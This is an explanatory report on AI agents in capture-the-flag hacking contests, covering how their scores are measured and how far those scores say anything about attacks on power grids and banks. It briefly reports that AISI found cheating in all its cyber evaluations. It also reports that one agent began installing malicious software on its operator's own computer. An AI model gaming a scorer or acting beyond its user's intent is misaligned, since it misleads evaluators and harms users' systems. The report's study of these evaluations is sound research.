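# AI agents in hacking competitions and the risk of automated attacks on power grids and banks

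## Hacking contests, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which teams win points by recovering hidden strings of text, known as flags, from deliberately vulnerable systems. Students, hobbyists and professional security researchers have competed in them for decades, and DEF CON, a large hacker conference, has hosted a well-known one since 1996. More recently, AI agents have entered too. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step in a loop, without a person typing each instruction. Some agents have placed high among human teams, and people now cite these results in arguments about whether AI could break into the computers that run power grids and banks. Judging those arguments requires some knowledge of how a contest differs from a real intrusion and how industrial equipment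 differs from an office computer.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a front-door lock opens when someone lifts the handle and turns it at the same time. The defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. In computing, the flaw may be in the software or in how its owner has configured it. The lift-and-turn trick is an exploit; the software equivalent is code, or a sequence of actions, that makes use of a vulnerability. A burglar who discovers the defect before the manufacturer hears of it has a zero-day, which the manufacturer cannot yet fix. When the manufacturer finds out and sends its customers a new bolt, the bolt is a patch. It protects only the houses whose owners fit it. The other houses are now at greater risk, because any burglar can read about the trick.

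According to *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a zero-day software flaw could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and mainly the more capable and better-funded attackers used them. Once a zero-day becomes public, other people build reusable tools around it, sometimes within days, and those tools endanger every unpatched machine. The NCSC adds that attackers of all levels often turn to such tools first. An AI agent could therefore enable a good deal of crime without discovering anything new, by competently exploiting published flaws in systems whose owners are slow to patch them.

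### How the contests work

Most CTFs are Jeopardy-style contests, in which teams solve separate puzzles in any order and face no opponent who responds. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA that drew on data from 879 public events, found this to be the typical format. Each puzzle comes as a file to download, a remote server to attack, or both. In an exploitation puzzle (called "pwn"), the organisers might run a faulty program on a server, and a player who sends the program more data than it has room for makes it crash and print the flag. Other categories ask players to take apart a compiled program, break a badly built cipher, trick a website into giving up its contents, or recover hidden data from a damaged file.

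The flag is usually a random string in a standard format. Nobody can guess it, so the scoring system can check a team's submission against the right answer without a judge. Many contests base a puzzle's final point value on how many teams had solved it when the contest closed, awarding more points when fewer teams succeeded because the puzzle was presumably harder. A team's total therefore depends partly on which other teams took part.

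In an attack/defence contest, each team runs vulnerable services, defends its own and attacks the others'. Teams typically earn points at regular intervals, such as every minute, for each machine they control. The rules normally require the services to stay available, so a team cannot protect itself by switching everything off. Janse van Rensburg and Baker regard this format as a more practical model of real security work than the puzzle format. It is also harder to run and riskier to host, so it appears mostly at private or invitation-only events. A strong team can shut the weaker ones out so early that their scores are almost useless as a measure of ability. Some related contests are purely defensive, such as the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, in which student teams protect a network from the organisers' hackers.

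Bug-finding contests use real software rather than artificial targets. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes the best-known example, Pwn2Own, where contestants try to break into a laptop with a fully patched operating system through the latest version of a web browser. At the 2016 event, one competitor, known as Loki, demonstrated new vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Apple Safari over two days and earned $145,000. He reported the flaws to the software makers, who issued fixes. The demonstrations took minutes, but Loki had studied browsers for years and prepared at length, so this kind of contest measures the results of long research more than speed.

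### Why AI evaluators adopted them

CTFs were useful to security professionals long before AI agents took part. Attacking a server without permission is a crime in most countries, but a contest provides targets that are meant to be attacked. *Cyber Security Competitions*, an introduction from CTFd, which makes a widely used contest platform, describes how hackers use contests to test their skills, companies use them to recruit, and everyone learns from them. Contests are also convenient for measuring AI agents. An agent can't harm bystanders as long as the isolation holds, a program can score thousands of attempts, and human teams' scores are already available for comparison.

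Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered Claude in seven contests in 2025 and has explained why. Public contests pit a model against people ranging from high-school students to professional researchers. The puzzles are new, so the answers cannot be in the model's training data. Events that last for days test whether an agent can keep track of its work over that time, and they leave the developer too little time to improve the model during the event. In defensive contests, the model also faces a human opponent who notices a weakness and adapts.

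Organisers and players of hacking contests tend to publish the puzzles and solutions afterwards. Janse van Rensburg and Baker recommend that organisers do so, because the wider community learns from them. But publication also makes it harder to measure AI models' skill, because a model trained a year later may have read the solutions. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), a contest player's account of how AI is changing the field, describes the resulting trade-off. Researchers can reuse a fixed set of old puzzles repeatedly, but the answers may be in the models' training data. A live contest happens only once, but it gives stronger evidence of skill on unfamiliar problems.

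Machines competed in hacking contests before language models were capable of it. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, an attack/defence contest without human players. Its stated purpose was defence, although the systems had to attack to win. According to DARPA's *CGC* page, more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems had to find and patch flaws in unfamiliar software on a network with no outside connection. Patches that slowed a program down lost points, and Brumley, whose company built the winning system, writes that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, running the flawed original could be better. His system, Mayhem, won the $2 million first prize and went on to the human contest at DEF CON, where it came last of 15 teams, although it had been ahead of some of them for two of the three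 days. Mayhem contained no language model. It tested programs with many automatically generated inputs and analysed their code mathematically, and it could look only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed into it. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said in DARPA's announcement (2016) that the event had given "clear proof of principle" for automated defence at machine speed.

### The stages of an intrusion

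A real intrusion is longer and has more parts than a contest puzzle. The NCSC's guide divides it into four stages: surveying the target, getting into a position to exploit a weakness, breaching the system, and carrying out the attacker's aim. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which lists 15 goals that an intruder may pursue along the way.

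An intruder attacking a company starts by collecting information, perhaps by finding staff names on LinkedIn and scanning the machines that the company exposes to the internet. The intruder may then get in through an unpatched server, a malicious email attachment or an infected USB stick at a trade fair. The first machine is seldom the one the intruder wants, so the next step is to obtain higher privileges, ideally an administrator's account, which the NCSC calls "an attacker's Holy Grail", and use them to move to other machines. The intruder then carries out the objective, which might be copying confidential files, creating payments into a bank account, or wiping computers. The intruder has to avoid detection throughout, and may switch off monitoring for a time. Stages can repeat, and the groundwork for a targeted attack can take months.

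The following table sets these stages against what a typical Jeopardy-style puzzle demands.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Place in a Jeopardy-style puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Gathers information on an organisation, its staff and its exposed machines | Mostly absent: the organisers hand over the file or the server's address |
| Getting in | Exploits a flaw, steals a password or deceives an employee | Tested for technical flaws; there are no employees to deceive |
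| Gaining privileges | Turns limited access into an administrator's rights | Seldom tested: the first working exploit usually yields the flag |
| Moving between machines | Uses stolen passwords and trusted connections to reach other systems | Absent: each puzzle stands alone |
| Reaching the objective | Steals, alters or destroys data, or manipulates equipment | Reduced to reading the flag |
| Staying unnoticed | Hides activity and disables monitoring | Absent: nobody is watching for the intruder |

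There are exceptions, as some organisers supply whole virtual machines to break into and some puzzles have several parts. But a puzzle built around a remote server mainly exercises what MITRE labels initial access and execution, two of its 15 goals. Puzzles about ciphers or damaged files don't correspond to any single stage, and they test analytical skills that defenders also need. Janse van Rensburg and Baker therefore call the Jeopardy format more gamified and less representative of realistic security skills than its alternatives, though they think organisers can largely correct for this by choosing suitable puzzles.

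According to the same survey, however, harder contests concentrate on the categories closest to real exploits, and working out how to exploit an unfamiliar program is among the scarcer skills in an intrusion. A contest puzzle is also guaranteed to have a solution, while someone attacking a real server may spend weeks on a machine with no usable flaw. But the real attacker can give up and try another company.

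### Office IT and operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts industrial control systems as OT, along with transport systems and the controls for a building's heating or door locks. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, accounts and customer records. An intruder who controls every office computer in an electricity company would still need access to its OT to control the flow of electricity.

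According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the first concern in IT is usually to keep data confidential and correct, and restarting a server is an acceptable way to fix a problem. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the physical process, and a restart may be unacceptable because the process runs continuously. Patching is therefore slow, since the vendor and the operator both need to test an update thoroughly and the operator then has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. OT components often last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for IT, and by then the vendor may no longer issue patches. Many OT systems also lack encryption, error logs or even password protection.

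Known flaws in industrial control systems stay unfixed for longer than those in office systems. Isolation used to compensate for this, but operators have been replacing older proprietary equipment with ordinary network technology and connecting it to corporate systems, so an attacker is now more likely to find a path from the office to the plant. However, the networks often use unfamiliar protocols and operating systems, and an attacker who wants a particular physical result has to understand the industrial process as well as the computers. Sites may also have separate safety systems that bring the process to a safe state if, for example, pressure exceeds its limit. Operators traditionally kept these apart from the other controls, although some modern designs let the two communicate. The skills differ enough that MITRE keeps a separate catalogue for attacks on industrial control systems,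 which covers 12 attacker goals according to its *Updates* (2026) page.

Infrastructure is critical if its failure would seriously harm a society, whatever technology it uses. Examples include electricity, water and payment systems. A chocolate factory runs on operational technology (OT) but is not critical in this sense. A national payment system is critical even though it handles data, and an attacker could do serious harm by making its records unavailable or wrong, without affecting any machinery. According to NIST, however, all critical infrastructure contains OT. Even a bank's data centre has cooling equipment and electronic doors.

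### From a contest score to a blackout

Predicting attacks on grids or banks from the contest scores of AI agents requires several assumptions. The first is that an agent able to solve isolated puzzles could also combine many such steps to take over a whole network without getting lost or caught. If the target's owner has patched the published flaws, the agent or the person directing it would need a stolen password, a deceived employee or a vulnerability that nobody has reported yet. Finding a vulnerability in mature software is a different task from finding one that a puzzle-setter has planted. The attacker would then have to use control of the network to disrupt essential services. For a power company, that means reaching the operational technology (OT) and producing an outage that operators cannot quickly reverse, and for a bank it means disrupting payments despite backups and checks.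 Finally, the defenders would have to be too slow, even though they can use the same agents to find and patch the flaws first.

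## How an AI agent solves a hacking challenge and how its success is scored

An AI agent starts a contest puzzle with the same description and the same file or server address as a human player. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold passes the model the puzzle and a list of tools, usually a command line and a way to run Python programs. The model responds with a guess about the weakness and a command to test it. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model then drops the guess, adjusts it or builds on it, and issues another command. This cycle may run for hundreds of turns. When a string in the flag format appears, the agent submits it for scoring.

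### A worked example

Suppose the puzzle is a file containing three numbers, n = 3233, e = 17 and c = 2790, with a hint that somebody has encrypted a message with RSA. RSA is a widely used cipher with a public key, here the pair n and e, which anyone may see. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number m, raises m to the power e, divides by n and keeps the remainder, which is the ciphertext c. The recipient holds a private number d and recovers the message by raising c to the power d and again keeping the remainder after division by n. With "mod n" standing for that remainder:

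c = m^e mod n, and m = c^d mod n

Whoever made the key multiplied two prime numbers to get n, and anyone who can find those primes can calculate d. Real keys typically have an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical way to factor a properly made one. An n of four digits takes a fraction of a second. An agent might proceed like this:

1. It prints the file. The model notes that n is very small and guesses that factoring it will work.
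2. It runs a short program that divides 3233 by 2, 3, 4 and so on. The output is 53, and 3233 ÷ 53 = 61, so the primes are 61 and 53.
3. It subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 60 × 52 = 3120. The private number d is the one for which 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3120. Python returns d = 2753, and indeed 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.
4. It computes 2790^2753 mod 3233 and gets 65.
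5. It checks the answer by encrypting 65 again, which gives back 2790. In ASCII, the standard numbering of characters, 65 is the capital letter A, so the agent submits "A" in the required flag format.

Contest organisers would hide a longer string behind a less obvious weakness, but the order of work would be much the same.

### Where attempts go wrong

A small misreading can make an attempt fail. Computers store a number as a row of bytes, and some systems put the least significant byte first. A file in that order would hold the ciphertext 2790 as the bytes E6 and 0A, in hexadecimal notation. An agent that reads them the other way round gets 58,890 and decrypts it into nonsense. The agent can detect the mistake by checking whether the number is larger than 3232, the largest possible ciphertext, since a ciphertext is a remainder after division by 3233.

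False trails tend to use up more turns. In some RSA puzzles, the message m is so short that m^e is smaller than n, so the remainder after dividing by n is m^e itself, and an ordinary e-th root recovers m. Here the 17th root of 2790 is about 1.6, which isn't a whole number, so this method cannot work. An agent that has already planned to use it may still spend many turns trying variants.

In long sessions the agent can also lose track of what it has done. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hundreds of turns of command output will overflow it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy called compaction. In its tests on software, mathematics and medicine, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with the model's summary of them whenever the running text passed 130,000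 tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). If the summary omits a failed approach, the agent may try it again. The researchers also had a separate model stop any run in which three or more submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer. On three of their five benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way, before using all the tokens they were allowed.

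McFadyen and most of her co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI and Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests, have also studied how agents fail at hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that many older models stopped making progress early because they struggled to keep track of the state of their work, recover from failed steps and plan over long stretches.

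### Token budgets, scaffolds and elicitation

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Evaluators cap it to keep tests affordable and to compare models on equal terms. When most models got stuck early in an attempt, a modest cap seemed harmless because extra tokens mainly made the tests more expensive.

AISI and Irregular found that this had changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about 8% more of AISI's task set. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is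 cheap for attackers as well as evaluators.

Extra tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the token budget on a set of software-engineering problems, from 16 million to 30 million, scores rose by 0.3 percentage points. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models in their analysis were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) suggests that extra effort helps most where an agent can check its own work, which is easy in hacking puzzles because an exploit either produces the flag or fails. In AISI's high-budget runs, the agents also learned whether a submission was correct. Contest players get the same feedback, but someone searching a company's network for valuable data has no scoring program to check what they find.

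The scaffold also affects how well an agent performs. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. They changed its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it organised long tasks, but not the model itself. Its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a success rate of 25%. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. The pairing of scaffold and model could change results in attack/defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. They work for a company that develops one such scaffold, so they have an interest in the finding, though it is consistent with AISI's.

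Evaluators use the term elicitation for getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. When a test involves little elicitation, a determined user may get more out of the model than the test did. Many early studies used plain scaffolds and small token budgets, so their scores are best read as lower bounds. Small budgets probably understate the abilities of recent models more than those of older ones, which gained less from extra tokens.

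### Repeated attempts

Language models choose each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same puzzle can take different routes. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle with probability p in any single attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

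1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so the agent has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 per attempt, the ten attempts would cost $100. Irregular prefers to express such results as the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Here it would be about $33.

Putting an average success rate into the formula overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts whenever puzzles differ in difficulty for the agent, because the attempts are then not independent. An average of 30% across ten puzzles could mean that the agent has a 30% chance on each, or that it always solves three and never solves the other seven, perhaps because they require a technique the model doesn't know. In the second case, ten attempts at each puzzle would still solve only three. Real results usually lie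 between these extremes. If the agent had a 60% chance on five of the puzzles and none on the rest, the average would again be 30%, and ten attempts at each would almost certainly solve those five.

Attempts on a real server can also interfere with one another. A failed first attempt may crash the program, lock an account or alert an administrator, which lowers the second attempt's chance of success. An evaluator can avoid this by restoring the target to its original state before every run. Repetition also requires a way to recognise success. In a contest, finding the flag confirms it, but if ten attempts produced conflicting reports about whether a program contains a flaw, a person would have to work out which is right.

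Someone running an agent with a fixed number of tokens must choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the share of solved problems from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are more like hacking puzzles, the share rose only from 66% to 72%. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On a set of 12 hard mathematics problems, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

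Published scores depend on how the evaluator counts successes. AISI usually reports the average success rate over all attempts. Other evaluators report the share of puzzles an agent solved at least once, which is always at least as high as the average.

### Fixed sets of challenges

To compare models, evaluators give them all the same collection of puzzles. One of the best-known collections, Cybench, has 40 tasks, including some from past public contests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists results for eight models, all now old. Scores include partial credit for completing some of the steps in a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 0.26 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview with 0.22, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest, 0.07. One task is a harder version of the RSA puzzle above. The key is too large to factor directly, but the player knows certain digits of both primes and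 can work out the rest because the primes multiply to n. On that task, o1-preview received three-quarters of the credit and Claude 3 Opus received none.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues note that AI companies widely adopted Cybench. They also mention NYU CTF Bench, a larger collection that researchers have used both to train and to test agents, which adds to the risk that an agent remembers the answers. Both sets are public and now mainly of historical interest, since the models that scored 25% or less on Cybench are several generations behind the current ones.

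AISI keeps its own suite private. It covers the usual contest categories, such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest level is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years' experience in security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). For comparisons with older models, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, with 18 at the lowest level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and only 8 at expert level.

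In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice tasks. By the time of the Trends Report two years later, they solved half. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

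The figures measure how often an agent submitted the right string. They don't show whether it exploited the intended weakness, because the scoring program gives the same credit for any method of getting the flag. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score is therefore evidence of a particular skill only if someone has inspected the agent's commands.

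### Two figures for the same model

A few weeks after the Mythos Preview results, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published a comparison in which Mythos Preview scored lower than before. The later figures in the table come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings. The calculation in the last column may explain the difference.

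| Model | Expert tasks, AISI's first post | Expert tasks, AISI's later comparison | Successes in 105 attempts that would give the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not yet tested | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | not stated | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not yet tested | 48.6% | 51 |

The most likely explanation is that AISI had added expert tasks. It normally gives a model five attempts at each task, so the eight expert tasks in the 70-task subset make 40 attempts, and 29 successes out of 40 is 72.5%, which rounds to 73%. The four later figures cannot come from 40 attempts. At five attempts per task, the smallest number of tasks that would produce all four is 21, which makes 105 attempts. Reports of the collection's size also indicate that it has changed. The Decoder gives 95 tasks, while McFadyen and colleagues analysed results on 71.

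This remains an inference from rounded percentages. A score of 77 out of 105 would also round to 73%, so AISI may have repeated or rescored the same tasks. A change in the model is a less plausible cause, because the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI later received performed better than the original. If the calculation is right, the gap of 2.8 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview amounts to three successes in 105 attempts. The Decoder notes that this gap is within the margin of error, so the gap is no basis for ranking the two models.

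### Time horizons

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR, a research non-profit, popularised a measure called the time horizon, which accounts for difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

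To calculate one, evaluators first need a human time for every task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Next, they record how often the model solves each task and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If P is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve has the form

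P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h and b are the two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the results as closely as possible. The meaning of h becomes clear when t = h. The fraction t/h is then 1, so P = 1/2, and h is the 50% horizon. The number b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

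P / (1 − P) = (h/t)^b

A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Setting the right-hand side equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

If b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour and a 20% chance of solving a 16-hour task. If b = 2, success falls more sharply as tasks get longer, and the same model's 80% horizon would be half its 50% horizon, or two hours. If b = 0.5, success falls more gradually, and its 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of its 50% horizon, or 15 minutes.

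AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses the 80% horizon. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. On a curve with b = 1, the model's 50% horizon would be 64 minutes. Anyone comparing horizons from different sources should therefore check which success rate each one uses. AISI's estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite. Human time is a rough guide to difficulty, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

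### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon on its hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. The estimate was the same for 50% and 80% success, as the formula predicts when the steepness b is constant across models. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on the 80% horizons of leading models since late 2024. At the revised rate, the horizon would become nearly six times as long in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier rate.

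Two checks support the faster estimate. When AISI recalculated the doubling time leaving out each model in turn, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, which use a separate set of problems. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump, and it cautions against treating the fitted line as a forecast.

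All these estimates depend on a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept the cap low so that it could compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its later study of token budgets, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% horizon of the best current models from roughly two hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so the doubling time was about three-eighths shorter. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

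The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the longest task in the suite, as of May 2026, took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation beyond any task the agents attempted.

### Puzzles that have become too easy

The suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

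Such results barely constrain the time horizon, because the fitting procedure estimates it from the point where success begins to fall. If a model still succeeds every time on the longest tasks, a curve that drops after 15 hours fits the data about as well as one that drops after 100. AISI's margins of error for the two models therefore extend far upwards. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons.

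A time horizon of roughly two hours doesn't mean that a model becomes unreliable on everything that takes longer. A perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more is possible at the same budget, probably because the curve takes every task into account, including shorter ones that the models sometimes fail. Mythos Preview's scores on expert tasks also suggest this. It failed more than a quarter of its attempts at them in AISI's first test, although that test allowed 20 times as many tokens and used the earlier version of the model. Some puzzles evidently require rare knowledge but don't take an expert very long, while others are long but straightforward.

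Irregular's puzzles are approaching the same limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once in tests Irregular ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt in two of the three categories, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 94% and 85% in those categories, so there was little room for improvement. In the third category, evasion, however, the new model succeeded in only 52% of attempts, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

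The two models still score differently on harder tests. Irregular also has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no guarantee of an easy way in. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

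## Results of contests between AI agents and human teams

The result of a live contest depends on who enters, how long each team plays and how much people help the agents. Most published scores come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, such as those that sell AI models, hacking agents or security training.

### Palisade Research's contests in 2025

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive abilities of AI, held a contest called AI vs. Humans. It worked with Hack The Box, a company that runs contests and sells cybersecurity training. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the design. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering. The AI teams competed for $7,500 in prizes, and their agents had to work autonomously. To make it easy for these teams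 to compete, the organisers chose puzzles that a player could solve without attacking a remote server. They aimed for puzzles hard enough that one of Palisade's existing agents would solve about half.

Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, one solved 18 and the other two solved 14. The highest-placed agent, CAI, came 20th of 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one puzzle. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20. Ties went to the faster team, so CAI was the fastest of those that solved 19. (Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves, but this doesn't affect CAI's place.) The puzzle that no agent solved was also the hardest for people. Anthropic reports that about 14% of the participating human teams solved it.

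Three agents that took very different amounts of work to build each solved 19 puzzles. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops CAI, spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while one individual spent 17 hours on his. Palisade gave Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, instructions for CTFs. The underlying models probably mattered more here than months of engineering, although another of Palisade's designs solved only 14. Palisade also invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, but none took part, so the contest did not test most commercial agents.

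Five days later, two of the AI teams entered Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, alongside 8,129 human teams. Its 62 puzzles covered a much wider range of categories, and about two-thirds required interacting with a remote machine. CAI solved 20 and finished 859th, which Petrov and Volkov describe as the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two puzzles. Palisade had not designed its scaffold to work with remote machines, so these scores mainly reflect missing tools.

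Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a 50% time horizon of about one hour. They measured human time as the median participant's time from opening a puzzle to submitting its flag, whereas AISI uses experts' times. The estimate stayed at a similar order of magnitude when they based it on higher-ranked teams.

### Claude in student and professional contests

The table gives Claude's results in the seven contests that Anthropic, which sells access to the model, entered in 2025.

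| Contest | Type | Puzzles solved | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), western qualifier, February | Student teams defend a network for 8 hours | not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF, March | Puzzles aimed at high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Palisade's contest | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| CCDC, western regional, March | Student teams defend a network for 16 hours | not applicable | 6th of 9 |
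| PlaidCTF, April | Expert puzzles | 0 | no solves |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Expert puzzles | 0 | no solves |
| Airbnb, June | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude's entry in AI vs. Humans is almost certainly the agent that Petrov and Volkov list as "FCT", which came from an AI laboratory and had the same score and rank, 30th. Petrov and Volkov rank it among 403 teams, while Anthropic ranks it among 161, evidently because Anthropic left out most of the teams that solved nothing.

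The researcher responsible for that entry was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. He then went back to moving while several copies of Claude worked on different puzzles. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd, ahead of every other AI team, if it had started on time. At picoCTF, by contrast, a researcher spent part of the event typing information about the puzzles into a chat window and discussing them with Claude. Progress was slowest during those periods and much faster when Claude could use Kali Linux, an operating system with many security tools installed.

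In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and fell to 39th. It solved the easier puzzles quickly, but extra time helped little with the harder ones. Claude solved no puzzles at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of the teams also solved none.

Conditions were less equal in the defensive contests. In the February qualifier, the organisers' hackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the students. In the regional round, Claude did not have to protect security cameras and other physical devices, because Anthropic could not reproduce the students' equipment. Claude also failed in ways that a person would not. One server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters whenever anyone logged on, and the fish filled Claude's context window. The scaffold then summarised the session for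 a fresh copy of Claude, and the goal of logging on was lost.

Anthropic entered the national final of the same competition in April 2026. It faced ten student teams that had won their regional contests, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Each student team had eight members, while Anthropic ran as many as 32 agents with little help from its employees. The agents finished seventh among the 11 teams.

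The two security professionals who attacked Anthropic's team also relied heavily on AI, sometimes leaving Claude Code to work while they fetched lunch. During one such break, an agent found newly installed software on a defending team's machine, looked up the default password and broke in. Another attacker's agent started installing malicious software on his own computer to study how it worked. The professionals gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, whereas Anthropic's agents worked largely unsupervised in the final.

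### CAI's 2025 results

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that Jeopardy-style contests have become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They base this on the agent CAI's results in five events over a year, including an industrial systems contest run by the security company Dragos, where CAI briefly led and finished sixth. They work for Alias Robotics, which sells subscriptions to alias1, the language model at the centre of CAI, and their paper is also an advertisement.

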